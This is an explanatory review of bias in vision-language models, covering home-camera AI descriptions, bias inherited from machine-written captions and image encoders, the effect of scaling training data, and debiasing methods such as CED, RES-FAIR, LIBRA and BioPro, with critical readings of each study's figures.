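The 2024 MIT News article said language models might not yet be in use in real surveillance. Several companies now sell home cameras that write descriptions of their footage, and some use those descriptions to decide what happens next.

Amazon (2025) introduced Video Descriptions for Ring cameras in June 2025 and had extended the feature to more regions by August 2026. Each description covers only the main subject and what it is doing, as in "Two people are peering into a white car in the driveway." Short descriptions leave less room for comments on someone's appearance, but they also leave less room for details that could explain the action.

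According to Ring's *Video Descriptions, Single Event Alert (beta) and Unusual Event Alert (beta)*, the unusual-event feature relies on the video descriptions and notifies the owner only when an event differs from recent patterns. It uses past motion and the type of activity, and owners can read why it marked an event as unusual. Ring doesn't specify whether a visitor's appearance can affect whether an event is marked as unusual.

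Wyze's *Stop False Alarms* (2025) announced a filter that builds on the company's AI descriptions and ranks events from 1 to 5. A robot vacuum cleaner scores 1 and a package delivery scores 3. Examples of a 5 are breaking glass, a gunshot and "an unknown person lingering near your door". Wyze doesn't make clear whether the filter reads the finished text or works directly from the video. If it reads the text, the word "lingering" could give an ordinary caller the same score as a gunshot. GPT-4 used that word for a person who was only waiting for someone to answer the door.

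Ring doorbells can also respond to the visitor. Amazon says Alexa+ Greetings uses Video Descriptions to work out who is at the door from what they are wearing, holding or doing. According to Ring's *Alexa+ Greetings*, Alexa follows the owner's instructions for delivery workers and salespeople, and asks other visitors for more information. A courier in ordinary clothes could be harder to recognise than one in uniform. If the model also used race or gender to guess the visitor's role, the bias would affect whom Alexa questions. Amazon's *Use Ring AI Features with Alexa+* gives "A pizza delivery man is at the front door" as a sample announcement, which states a gender and a job.

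Google offers descriptions for its Nest cameras in 20 countries, according to its *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. Owners can search their recordings with phrases such as "Unfamiliar visitor". In a sample daily summary, Google names people the system recognises and describes a stranger as "someone in a white T shirt", which avoids any group label. Android Authority reports that owners can also start a home routine with nearly any event they can describe in a prompt, such as a delivery or a raccoon. An owner could presumably write "a suspicious person", which would leave the model to decide who looks suspicious.

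None of these documents describes a camera that calls the police on its own. The camera usually sends an alert, and the owner can watch the video before acting. That makes these products less dangerous than the system Jain and colleagues considered, but an owner who has just read that someone is "lingering" may watch the clip with that word in mind.

Camera makers publish little about errors in their AI descriptions. Ring lists poor light, fast movement, distance and bad weather as reasons for inaccurate descriptions, and mentions guardrails that keep the text "appropriate". The pages from Ring, Wyze, Amazon and Google give no error rates by perceived group. No independent audit of a home camera's descriptions by perceived group appears to be public. Such an audit would need to record how the camera described each visitor and whether it alerted the owner, because a camera could describe two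 people equally politely but alert the owner about only one.

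## Models trained on biased captions or built on biased image encoders

A meme detector or a doorbell camera uses each description once, to decide about one image. Developers also train new models on descriptions, and a stereotype in those captions can then affect every picture the new model processes. Even without captions, a model can inherit bias from its image encoder, the component that turns a picture into numbers, because developers often reuse an existing one.

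### Longer captions as training data

COCO's human-written captions are short and mention fewer than half of the objects in the photographs. More detailed captions tend to make vision-language models perform better, so developers now use AI models to write or expand captions. In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) tested whether the extra detail adds gender bias, and whether a captioner trained on the more detailed captions learns that bias.

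They compared COCO's human captions with three enriched sets for the same photographs:

- For CapsFusion, ChatGPT merges the human caption with one from BLIP.
- For FuseCap, ChatGPT merges the human caption with details from several vision models, such as an object detector.
- For ShareGPT4V, GPT-4V writes a long caption from the image.

They then trained four copies of BLIP, one on each set of captions, and had every copy describe a separate set of COCO photographs.

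One of their bias measures was LIC, which is positive when captions give away a person's gender more than human captions do. Another starts from recall, the percentage of the objects in a photograph that its caption mentions. Recall disparity compares recall for photographs of men and of women, one type of object at a time:

Disparity = (1/m) Σ |R_man,j − R_woman,j|,

where j is a type of object, such as a handbag, and m is the number of types. If captions mention 60 per cent of the handbags in photographs of men and 40 per cent of those in photographs of women, handbags contribute 20 points to the average.

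In each cell of the table, the number before the arrow describes the training captions, and the number after it describes the captions written by the copy of BLIP trained on them.

| Training captions | Length in tokens | Recall | Wrong gender (%) | LIC | Recall disparity | Captions with an invented object (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO (human) | 11 → 11 | 42.6 → 45.7 | 0 → 3.1 | 0 → 5.5 | 7.0 → 7.8 | 0 → 4.7 |
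| CapsFusion | 17 → 15 | 44.6 → 48.0 | 1.4 → 4.2 | 1.2 → 6.3 | 7.6 → 8.8 | 3.5 → 7.2 |
| FuseCap | 40 → 42 | 59.4 → 56.9 | 3.2 → 4.8 | 14.3 → 17.3 | 9.9 → 16.3 | 9.2 → 13.2 |
| ShareGPT4V | 166 → 154 | 61.7 → 56.3 | 2.5 → 3.4 | 17.4 → 14.3 | 24.9 → 30.5 | 20.7 → 21.5 |

All three sets of enriched captions scored worse than the human captions on every measure of bias and hallucination. FuseCap's caption for a photograph of a woman smiling over her dinner adds a smiling man with red hair and black glasses who isn't in the photograph.

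LIC uses COCO's human captions as its standard, so their LIC of 0 doesn't mean that they are unbiased. The zeros for wrong genders and invented objects probably have a similar cause.

The best evidence that training passes on the bias comes from comparing the four trained copies, which described the same photographs and differed only in their training captions. The copy trained on human captions did best on all four measures. Compared with that copy, the one trained on ShareGPT4V's captions had almost four times the recall disparity and invented objects in more than four times as many captions.

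### How much training adds

Hirota and colleagues also conclude that training amplifies the problems in the captions, with an average of 30.9 per cent more gender bias and 59.5 per cent more hallucination (mentions of things that aren't in the image). The hallucination figure matches the average relative rise in the share of mentioned objects that are invented. That share rose from 2.2 to 4.4 per cent for CapsFusion, from 4.0 to 6.3 for FuseCap and from 5.7 to 6.9 for ShareGPT4V. CapsFusion started with the lowest share, and its rise of 2.2 points is a relative increase of 100 per cent, the largest of the three.

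They don't show how they calculated the 30.9 per cent, and none of their three gender measures alone gives that average. The closest is recall disparity, which rose by about 34 per cent on average across the enriched sets.

Both averages leave out the copy trained on human captions, because a percentage increase from zero is undefined. In points, that copy had the largest increases in wrong genders, LIC and invented objects, so some of the apparent amplification is probably ordinary error in captioning new photographs. Recall disparity is the exception. It rose by only 0.8 points for the human captions, compared with 5.6 for ShareGPT4V and 6.4 for FuseCap. Even this comparison is imperfect, because the scores before and after training come from different photographs.

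One result goes against amplification. A model trained on ShareGPT4V captions produced captions that revealed gender less than the originals, with an LIC of 14.3 compared with 17.4. Its smaller vocabulary may explain this, since it used fewer than 10,000 different words and the originals contain about 25,000.

### Whether detail causes the bias

Hirota and colleagues warn against making captions more descriptive, partly because LIC rises almost in a straight line with recall (R² = 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit). But the line has only four points, in two clusters, with COCO and CapsFusion in one and FuseCap and ShareGPT4V in the other. A straight line fits any two tight clusters well, whatever causes the gap between them. The caption sets also differ in which models wrote them, so the gap could come from the models as well as from the level of detail.

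Length alone can't explain this, because after training the FuseCap captions had a higher LIC than the ShareGPT4V ones but were about a quarter as long.

Some of the rise in LIC may also come from accurate details, such as the shirts, collars and ties that FuseCap lists. Recall disparity is harder to explain this way, because it counts only objects that are present. When a handbag is present, ShareGPT4V mentions it much more often in photographs of men than in photographs of women, perhaps because GPT-4V tends to leave out details that are typical for the person shown. The human captions show almost no such difference.

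The experiment used only two gender categories and didn't test race. It also didn't feed the captions to a classifier, so it can't show how many decisions they would change.

### Captions that leave no trace

Captions can influence a model that never handles text once it is in use. Nauen, Frolov and colleagues (2026), in *TextTeacher*, trained image classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs, with the help of machine-written captions. A frozen language model, meaning one that the training leaves unchanged, turns each caption into a vector. The classifier then learns from two goals at once, by minimising

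L = λ · α · L_text + (1 − λ) · L_label.

L_label is low when the classifier predicts the right label, and L_text is low when the classifier's internal numbers for an image match the caption's vector. The weight λ was usually 0.5, and α keeps the two goals at a similar strength. After training, the developers discard everything connected with text.

When Nauen and colleagues replaced half of the labels with wrong ones, captions raised accuracy from 63.2 per cent to 71.6 per cent. If captions can correct for wrong labels, they could plausibly also teach the classifier a stereotype.

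Nauen and colleagues warn that gender, racial and cultural biases could pass through the captions into the classifier and be hard to detect there. They didn't measure whether this happens, and ImageNet consists mostly of images of objects and animals. Unlike IntMeme, a classifier trained this way produces no text to check, so an auditor would have to compare its errors across groups.

### What an image encoder contributes

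The best-known image encoder is part of CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a vector. CLIP is trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the web. It learns to produce more similar vectors for an image and its own caption than for an image and another image's caption.

A developer can use CLIP without further training for the task, which researchers call zero-shot use. To search a photo album for "a dog on a beach", a program encodes the phrase and returns the images with the closest vectors. To classify a photograph, it compares the image with several phrases, such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat".

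The image encoder can also be part of a larger model such as LLaVA, which connects it to a language model that writes the description. If the encoder places photographs of Black men close to the word "criminal", a zero-shot classifier will use that closeness when it assigns labels. In a model like LLaVA, the connection and the language model could pass the association on to the text, weaken it or replace it with their own.

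### A strong link in image search

In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) studied zero-shot use of two sizes of CLIP and BLIP-2, a model that also encodes images and text. They tested whether the encoders associate groups with pleasant or unpleasant things.

For each portrait, they measured how close its vector w is to the 25 most pleasant words in a list (A) and the 25 most unpleasant (B):

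bias(w) = [mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)] / SD,

where SD is the standard deviation of the similarities to all 50 words. Suppose a portrait has an average similarity of 0.20 to the pleasant words and 0.23 to the unpleasant ones, with a standard deviation of 0.03. Its score is −1, so the encoder places it closer to the unpleasant words.

Black women scored lowest on this type of measure, followed by Black men. White men and women scored above average, and Asian women scored highest.

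Ghate and colleagues then used each portrait as a search query. The encoder retrieved the 500 closest of about 20,000 words, each in a neutral sentence such as "This is the word happy", and the researchers averaged people's pleasantness ratings for those words. They checked whether portraits with lower bias scores also retrieved less pleasant words. For each of six groups, they used 1,000 portraits, drawn from 597 real faces and blends of them. Other versions of the experiment used words to search for images, or measured closeness to a group instead of pleasantness.

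The average Spearman correlation across 114 analyses was 0.83, where 1 means that two measures rank things in the same order and about 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Forty-two of these analyses were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The four experiments on bias itself had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.91.

The high correlation is partly to be expected, because the bias score and the search use the same vectors and the same similarity measure. A portrait close to 25 unpleasant words will usually be close to many other unpleasant words. Ghate and colleagues argue that the link isn't automatic, because its strength varied. When sentences naming a group were used to retrieve general pictures with BLIP-2, the correlation was 0.86 for white women and 0.51 for Asian men.

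They also conclude that larger models pass on more bias. In the search with portraits of white women, for example, the correlation was 0.78 for the smaller CLIP and 0.88 for the larger one. But two sizes of one model are too few to establish a trend, and a higher correlation means only that the search follows the encoder's associations more closely, not that those associations are more negative.

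### No consistent link after further training

Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025), in *From Global to Local*, studied image encoders as components of larger systems. They chose ten CLIP models with similar general accuracy but different levels of bias, and connected each one to Phi-3, a small Microsoft language model, through a short network that translates image vectors into a form the language model can use. They trained only this connecting network, keeping the encoder and the language model frozen, and used the same training data for all ten systems.

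One of their two measures of bias in the encoder was MaxSkew. The encoder retrieves the 1,000 face images closest to a phrase such as "a smart person", and

MaxSkew = max over groups a of log(f_a / f′_a),

where f_a is the group's share of the retrieved images and f′_a is its share of the whole collection. If half of the collection shows women and 60 per cent of the retrieved images do, the value for women is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18. The other measure compares how often the encoder retrieves the correct caption for images of different groups.

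After training, the full systems captioned COCO photographs and answered questions about them. Ramos and colleagues measured differences in quality between groups and how strongly the captions and answers depended on gender or skin tone. They used LIC to measure this dependence in the captions.

Of 28 correlations between bias in the encoder and bias in the finished system, most were weak, and the strongest was 0.61, with a p-value of 0.06. An encoder that did better on lighter-skinned people also didn't reliably produce a system that did the same.

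With only ten systems, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant, so the test could easily have missed a moderate link. The results are better evidence against a strong, consistent link.

The bias measured in an encoder also depends on the test photographs. Ramos and colleagues grouped a collection of web images by content and scored 29 CLIP models on each group. The model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall was the most biased on photographs with guitars. An encoder's score on one set of images may therefore be a poor guide to its bias on the images in a later task, even before any further training.

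### Do the systems converge?

Ramos and colleagues suggest that the link disappears because every connecting network has to match the same frozen language model. To test this, they recorded each model's similarity score for every pair of images in a collection, then compared the patterns of scores between models. The average similarity between these patterns rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 after it.

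This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't train a version in which the language model could change. The similarity was also high to begin with.

More importantly, convergence doesn't remove bias. Suppose all ten finished systems described women as nurses twice as often as they did men. This bias wouldn't vary with the encoder, so the correlation couldn't detect it. Ramos and colleagues say that similar models should have similar biases. Their result means that choosing a less biased encoder may not help much, rather than that the finished systems are fair.

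The shared bias could come from the language model or from the training captions. According to the paper's review of earlier research, an encoder's original bias affected later vision tasks only when the new training data was scarce or biased. If so, the quality of the training captions, including the enriched ones, would matter more, but the experiment can't test this because all the systems had the same training data.

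### Whether the two results conflict

The table sets the two experiments side by side.

| | Image and word search | Captions and questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Two CLIP models and BLIP-2, as released | Ten CLIP models connected to Phi-3 |
| Further training | None | The connecting network |
| Bias in the encoder | Closeness to pleasant words or to a group | Uneven retrieval across groups |
| Bias in the task | Pleasantness or group of the results | Uneven quality, and answers or captions that depend on the group |
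| Data | Standard portraits, rated pictures and word lists | COCO and other web photographs, and face images |
| What the correlation ranks | Images or sentences within one model | Models against one another |
| Result | 0.83 on average | 0.61 at most, none significant |

Ghate and colleagues show that an encoder's associations reappear when a search program uses its vectors directly. Ramos and colleagues show that ranking encoders by bias doesn't predict the ranking of the systems built on them. These findings can both be true because the systems Ramos and colleagues studied also contain a trained network and a language model, which the search program doesn't use.

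The search and captioning results don't conflict as long as neither is applied to the other task. A correlation of 0.83 in search doesn't mean that a captioner built on the same encoder will write unpleasant things about the same faces. Sorting photographs with the encoder alone, as a program does when it compares a face with "a photo of a suspicious person", may still be unsafe even though the correlations for captioning are weak.

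Neither group of researchers tested this directly by giving the finished systems the portraits from the search experiment and asking for descriptions. If the faces closest to unpleasant words also received the least pleasant descriptions, the encoder's bias would have passed through the language model into the descriptions.

### Bias in the web data

An encoder learns its associations from image and caption pairs, so the choice of pairs should matter. Girrbach and colleagues measured how much it matters for LAION-400M. They used automatic classifiers to label the perceived gender and race of almost 200 million people in the images, and found that men and people perceived as Black or Middle Eastern appeared with crime-related and negative content more often than expected.

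They then counted how often each gender appears in images whose captions contain certain categories of words. A straight-line formula based on these counts predicted 60 to 70 per cent of the gender bias in CLIP and in the image generator Stable Diffusion. The remaining 30 to 40 per cent could come from indirect associations, the training method or errors in the labels. They didn't retrain a model on altered data, which would have tested more directly whether these patterns in the data cause the bias.

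The race labels are less certain than the gender labels. Agreement between the classifier and human annotators was only moderate (kappa = 0.64), but agreement between two humans was barely higher (0.65).

### From 400 million pairs to 2 billion

Some developers hoped that more data would reduce the stereotypes. In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) compared older CLIP models of the same design, some trained on LAION-400M and others on a later collection of 2 billion image-text pairs. The newer encoders in use today were trained on other data, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

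Each model matched each of 597 standard portraits with one of eight labels: "human being", "animal", three species of ape, "thief", "criminal" and "suspicious person". The table shows the percentage of men each model labelled "criminal". ViT-L-14 is the largest of the three models.

| Model | Black men, 400M | Black men, 2B | White men, 400M | White men, 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 89 | 49 | 63 | 27 |
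| ViT-B-32 | 99 | 80 | 89 | 33 |
| ViT-L-14 | 12 | 77 | 8 | 61 |

When trained on more data, the smaller models used "criminal" less often and the large one used it far more. Birhane and colleagues report that its use by the large model rose by 65 per cent for Black men and 69 per cent for Latino men, but these figures are percentage points, so the relative increases are much greater.

However, looking only at "criminal" exaggerates the change. In the large model, "suspicious person" fell by 65 points for Black men while "human being" rose by only one, so the model had mostly swapped one hostile label for another. The headline figures leave out women, for whom the results worsened most clearly. "Human being" fell by 56 points for white women, 41 for Latinas and 15 for Black women.

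After training on more data, ViT-B-32 labelled fewer Black men and fewer white men criminal, but the gap between the two groups grew from 10 points to 46. In every row of the table, with either collection, Black men received the label more often than white men.

Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that different labels or wording could easily reverse some results. "A photo of a human being" is also an unusual caption for a portrait, which may have made the models more likely to choose the other labels. The collections also differ in more than size, because the developers of the larger one accepted captions that matched their images less closely.

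### Larger models and filtered data

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026) is a much broader comparison, covering 194 encoder models with 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. It measures worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst.

Of the two bias tests, only CelebA shows people. Models must tell whether the person in a celebrity photograph has blond hair. Most of the blond people in the collection are women, and models typically do worst on blond men. The other test, UrbanCars, places cars in misleading surroundings, such as a country car on a city street. ImageNet tests general ability. The table shows how strongly each factor correlates with the results.

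| Factor | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models often have better training data as well, so Sarridis and colleagues also compared models that differed only in size. In 26 such comparisons, the larger model gained 2.6 points on ImageNet on average but lost 0.6 on CelebA and 4.2 on UrbanCars. The loss on CelebA is small, and the larger model did better there in ten of the comparisons, so size by itself doesn't seem to have helped with images of people.

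The paper's evidence for carefully selected training data also comes mostly from UrbanCars, where models trained on DFNDR-2B, a filtered collection, scored 25 points higher than models trained on an unfiltered collection of similar size. On CelebA, the same models scored 78.0 and 77.7. Models trained on DFN-5B, another filtered collection, had the best CelebA score, 86.2, but that collection is also larger.

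Filtering training data can even be associated with stronger stereotypes. In *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) tested 131 CLIP models for associations between groups and pleasant or unpleasant things. The choice of training data predicted these associations better than any other factor they examined, and the model's architecture hardly mattered. Collections filtered to improve performance tended to produce more bias, especially when a neural network chose the image-caption pairs, which is also how developers made the DFN collections.

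Ghate and colleagues report that better-performing models often had stronger associations. But the highest correlations they give, 0.56 and 0.78, are for flowers against insects and musical instruments against weapons, which aren't social biases. For gender, the better models tended to associate men more with pleasant things, the opposite of what the researchers had expected from studies of people.

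The two findings about filtering are compatible because they concern different faults. Filtered data can help a model recognise that a man is blond, even though most blond people in its training images are women. The same filter may keep captions that describe some groups more favourably than others, because a caption can match its image closely and still contain a stereotype.

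## Methods that reduce the stereotype or its effect

Better training data doesn't reliably remove stereotypes, so researchers also try to correct models after training. They can change what the describing model writes or how the classifier uses it.

The simplest method is to add an instruction to the prompt. In their story test, Hirota and colleagues added a sentence asking Qwen2.5-VL-7B not to judge people by race, gender, age or other physical characteristics. The gender score fell only from 27.3 to 25.2. Stronger methods intervene inside the model or edit its finished text.

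### Mixing in another version of the person

When a model writes a description, it computes a probability for every possible next word. If "secretary" is much more likely after a photograph of a woman than after a matching photograph of a man, the difference comes from gender. *Mitigating Bias in Large Vision-Language Models via Counterfactual Ensemble Decoding* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces CED, a method that estimates both sets of probabilities and mixes them. CED alters the numbers that represent the original photograph, so it doesn't need a matching one.

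1. **Find a direction for gender.** The researchers train a simple classifier to tell the model's image vectors for women from those for men, using 1,000 photographs of each. The classifier's weights give a direction, d, along which the vectors for the two groups differ. They do this for every layer that processes the image.
2. **Steer the image.** For a new photograph, CED shifts each image vector h along d, away from the person's perceived gender: h′ = h − α · g · σ · d. Here g is the classifier's estimate of the gender, σ is the usual spread of vectors in that layer, and α sets the strength.
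3. **Compare the predictions.** The language model processes both the original and the steered image. Its middle and late layers can each give a provisional prediction of the next word, and CED picks the layer where the two predictions differ most.
4. **Mix them.** CED combines the two predictions from that layer, takes the next word from the result, and skips the remaining layers. It then repeats the comparison for the following word.

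For a possible next word y, let p be its probability with the original image and z the raw score behind that probability. Let p′ and z′ be the same quantities with the steered image. CED computes

u = −p log p and u′ = −p′ log p′,

w = e^(−γu) / (e^(−γu) + e^(−γu′)),

p_mix(y) = softmax[w z + (1 − w) z′],

where γ is usually 1 and softmax turns the scores for all the words into probabilities that add up to 1.

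In this invented example, the photograph shows a woman in an office, and there are only two possible words. The logarithms of their probabilities serve as raw scores.

| | "secretary" | "lawyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability with the original image | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the steered image | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Weight of the original, w | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Mixed probability | 0.73 | 0.27 |

The mixed scores are about −0.46 for "secretary" and −1.44 for "lawyer", which softmax turns into probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the photograph instead shows a man in the same office. If the steering works perfectly, the two rows of probabilities swap and the mixed scores stay the same. CED then removes the gap that would otherwise make the model 50 percentage points more likely to write "secretary" for the woman than for the man. Real steering is imperfect, so some of the gap remains.

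Xiao and colleagues intend the weights to favour confident predictions, but −p log p is also small when a word is very unlikely. In the example, the model gives "lawyer" almost no probability with the original image and favours it with the steered image, yet the original image's score for that word gets slightly more weight. This matters little in practice, since changing γ from 0.25 to 4 moved LLaVA-1.5's bias score only from 7.86 to 7.99. CED therefore works much like a plain average of the two sets of scores.

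A rule meant to keep implausible words out of the text may matter more because, by its formula, it stops CED from correcting the strongest stereotypes. CED drops any word whose probability with the original image is less than a tenth of the most likely word's. If the woman's photograph had given "lawyer" a probability of 0.05, CED would have dropped the word and written "secretary" every time. For the man, it would have kept both words.

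### What the mixing changed

Xiao and colleagues tested CED on three open models. In one test, the models chose between two occupations for the person in a generated image, such as lawyer and legal secretary, and then chose again for a version with the person's gender changed. The bias score is the average difference in probability between the two versions. The test used the ten most biased occupation pairs from a larger benchmark, so the starting scores are higher than usual.

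In another test, the models described the 700 VisBias photographs, and the researchers compared how often stereotyped words appeared for men and for women. The table shows the scores before and after CED, along with accuracy on MMBench, a general test of image understanding.

| Model | Gender bias in job choices | Accuracy of job choices (%) | Gap in stereotyped words (per 1,000) | MMBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
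| LLaVA-1.5 | 23.2 → 7.9 | 68.5 → 68.9 | 9.3 → 5.3 | 62.9 → 62.5 |
| Qwen3-VL | 15.7 → 4.1 | 77.7 → 76.0 | 11.7 → 6.5 | 83.9 → 81.7 |
| InternVL2 | 16.2 → 9.1 | 76.1 → 78.8 | 9.3 → 6.8 | 82.6 → 82.4 |

Bias in job choices fell by 61 per cent on average, and the gap in stereotyped words fell by 38 per cent. The gap in positive tone between descriptions of men and women fell by about two-thirds. A prompt that made the models explain possible bias before choosing also reduced bias in job choices, but with a larger loss of accuracy. For LLaVA-1.5, the bias score fell to 13.6 and accuracy fell to about 62 per cent.

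A method that narrows the gap between two versions of an image can also make the model less sure of the correct answer for one of them. In one published case, the correct answer was "legal secretary". Before CED, the model gave it a probability of 93.7 per cent for the original image and 77.3 per cent for the version with the gender changed. After CED, the probabilities were 75.5 and 82.2 per cent. The gap shrank from 16.4 points to 6.6, but the changed version now had the higher probability.

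CED was also tested on race, using a task where models had to pick the face that fits a word. Bias fell by 48 per cent on average. Before the correction, LLaVA-1.5 matched the word "terrorist" with Black faces 39 per cent of the time and with white faces 12 per cent. Afterwards the figures were 29 and 25 per cent. The choices were more even but still unfounded, because no face shows that someone is a terrorist.

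The published descriptions also raise a concern about accuracy. Without CED, LLaVA-1.5 described a female chief executive as wearing a brown jacket and a white shirt, and called her "an attractive subject for the photo". With CED, it dropped the word "attractive" but described her clothes as "a pink and white outfit". Both descriptions call her a woman, so CED didn't hide her gender, but at least one is wrong about her clothes. Xiao and colleagues scored the descriptions for stereotyped words and tone but didn't check whether they matched the photographs. MMBench consists of multiple-choice questions, so it wouldn't reveal invented details in longer text. A classifier that receives only the description couldn't detect such an error, which matters if a camera's owner is looking for someone by their clothes.

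CED needs full access to the model, which rules out most commercial systems. It took 7.80 seconds to write 128 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5.49 seconds for LLaVA-1.5 alone, an increase of 42 per cent. That test used one steered version of each image. Reducing racial stereotypes should take longer, because the researchers used four racial groups and so needed three steered versions. They also chose the steering strength separately for each model and test, using a tenth of the test data. A developer with a new task would need labelled data to do the same.

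### Removing a direction from the model's internal vectors

CED keeps the original image vector and adds a second one. Other methods change the vectors directly. *Unveiling the "Fairness Seesaw"* (Lan, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) works on the language model inside a vision-language model, where each layer adds its results to a running vector. The paper uses "residuals" for both the vector that enters a layer and the partial sum halfway through that layer.

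Their method, RES-FAIR, sends each residual straight to the model's output stage to see which answer it produces. The test questions are about groups, for example which gender would do a better job as a computer scientist. An answer such as "both" or "equal" marks the residual as fair, and an answer that names one group marks it as biased. Averaging over many questions gives a fair vector f and a biased vector b for each layer. For a new question, RES-FAIR takes the layer's output v and subtracts the part that lies along b:

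v′ = v − [(v · b) / (b · b)] b.

For example, if v is (3, 4) and b is (1, 0), v′ is (0, 4). RES-FAIR then projects v′ onto f to push the model towards fair answers. As printed, the formula for this step keeps only the part of v′ along f, so it discards other information about the image. But the models still answered general questions about images almost as well as before, so the version tested presumably keeps more of v′ than the printed formula does.

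The correction raised Qwen2.5-VL-32B's share of fair answers on the PAIRS images from 0.75 to 0.86 for gender and from 0.73 to 0.81 for race. The model's accuracy on general image questions barely changed, from 80.12 to 80.01 per cent. The three other models in the main results also improved. Lan and colleagues found that, without the correction, fair answers were most common in the intermediate layers and dropped sharply in the last one. Marin-Llobet and colleagues had found a similar pattern, in which associations with women faded before the output.

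These results concern the models' stated opinions about groups. A model could learn to say that both genders are equally capable and still write "nurse" for a woman in scrubs. The prompt also included an instruction not to treat the picture as strong evidence, whereas a model describing a picture should treat it as strong evidence. RES-FAIR's fair vector may encode which words to produce rather than how to treat people equally, because it comes from residuals that lead to words like "both". With some settings lowered, Qwen answered a question about computer scientists with "Fair fair".

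Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *DSO*, aim at decisions about particular people. In their example, a blind user asks who the doctor in the room is, and the model picks the man because it associates men with medicine. DSO changes an internal vector h into

h + λ(a ⊙ h + b),

where a and b are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, and λ lets the user choose how strong the correction is. The researchers learn a and b by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to rewards. An answer gets −1 if it follows the model's usual tendency for that occupation and +1 if it doesn't. The aim is for stereotyped and counter-stereotyped answers to be equally common in every occupation.

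Monteiro Paes and colleagues measure the gap for each occupation and average the gaps regardless of direction. Otherwise a model that favored men both as doctors and as nurses could look unbiased, because the first preference fits the stereotype, the second goes against it, and the two would cancel out. They say earlier steering methods often reduced the overall gap but widened the gaps within occupations.

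The reward doesn't depend on whether the answer is right. To protect the model's other abilities, DSO limits how much the model's answers can differ from the original model's, and it changes less than 0.005 per cent of the parameters. Like RES-FAIR, DSO targets answers to set questions, and neither method shows how it would affect free descriptions.

### Rewriting finished captions

A developer who can't change the captioner can correct its captions afterwards. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2023), in *Model-Agnostic Gender Debiased Image Captioning*, built LIBRA, an early system that does this, for the COCO captioners they had earlier scored with LIC. They made human-written captions more stereotyped, then trained a model to restore the originals.

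They created the stereotyped captions in three ways:

- A classifier guesses gender from a caption with the gender words masked. When it guesses wrong, the rest of the caption resembles those written about the other gender, so LIBRA swaps the gender word. "Woman" in a caption that mentions a tie might become "man".
- A language model replaces 15 per cent of the words, leaving the gender words alone. LIBRA keeps the new caption only if it makes gender easier to guess.
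- LIBRA applies both changes to the same caption.

During training, the rewriting model receives a photograph and a stereotyped caption with a fifth of its words hidden, and learns to produce the original caption. Hiding words forces the model to use the photograph. After training, it takes a photograph and a caption from any captioner, and writes a corrected caption.

LIBRA lowered LIC for all nine captioners tested, from 4.7 to 1.5 for UpDn, an older captioner, and from 2.4 to 0.3 for Oscar. The share of captions with the wrong gender fell for seven of the nine. The largest fall was for NIC, the weakest captioner, from 23.6 to 5.7 per cent. LIBRA also avoided the problem with Equalizer, which had corrected gender words but made the rest of the caption more gendered. On the same captioner, Equalizer raised LIC from 1.4 to 6.8, and LIBRA lowered it to 0.4.

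But LIBRA made two of the best captioners worse at naming gender. The error rate rose from 3.0 to 4.6 per cent for Oscar and from 3.5 to 4.1 per cent for GRIT. Hirota and colleagues found that many of the new errors with Oscar were in photographs that didn't show the person clearly. Without LIBRA, Oscar may have got these right by guessing from a skateboard or similar object, which usually works in COCO because most of its skateboarders are men.

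Learning from stereotyped captions mattered more for some captioners than for others. Hirota and colleagues also trained a version of LIBRA on captions with random changes. For UpDn, this version lowered LIC to 2.2, so most of the improvement came simply from learning to repair captions. For Oscar, it lowered LIC only to 2.0, compared with 0.3 for the full method.

LIC gives better scores to captions that make gender hard to guess, but these aren't always better descriptions. In one caption, LIBRA changed a man "standing" in front of a white truck to a man "posing" there. COCO's caption writers use "posing" mostly for women, so the change breaks a pattern and should help the score. It also adds the idea that he is showing himself to the camera, while all five human captions say he is standing. BLEU-4, which counts wording shared with the human captions, fell from 79.6 to 47.5, while CLIPScore,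 which compares the caption with the image, rose from 74.6 to 76.7. Hirota and colleagues argue that LIBRA gets lower BLEU scores because it doesn't copy the way people describe each gender. That is a fair criticism of BLEU, but "posing" is no more neutral than "standing".

### Keeping gender where the picture shows it

A correction that removes every mention of gender would also remove facts that a meme detector or a blind user may need. Lin and colleagues designed BioPro to remove gender only when the picture leaves it unclear. They take 5,000 pairs of generated images that differ mainly in gender, subtract one internal vector from the other in each pair, and find the few directions that account for most of the differences. If the columns of U are those directions, BioPro replaces a vector h with

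h′ = (I − UUᵀ)h,

which removes the part of h along them, as RES-FAIR does for its single biased vector. BioPro first checks how large that part is. A large value suggests that the person's gender is clearly visible, and BioPro then leaves the vector alone.

Lin and colleagues compared BioPro with LIBRA and with two instructions not to assign a gender when it is unclear. They used COCO photographs that annotators had marked as showing a man, showing a woman, or unclear. The table gives the percentage of LLaVA-1.5's captions that contained a gender word.

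| Method | Gender unclear | Gender clear |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Instruction 1 | 21.8 | 61.8 |
| Instruction 2 | 16.3 | 54.9 |
| BioPro | 23.0 | 68.7 |
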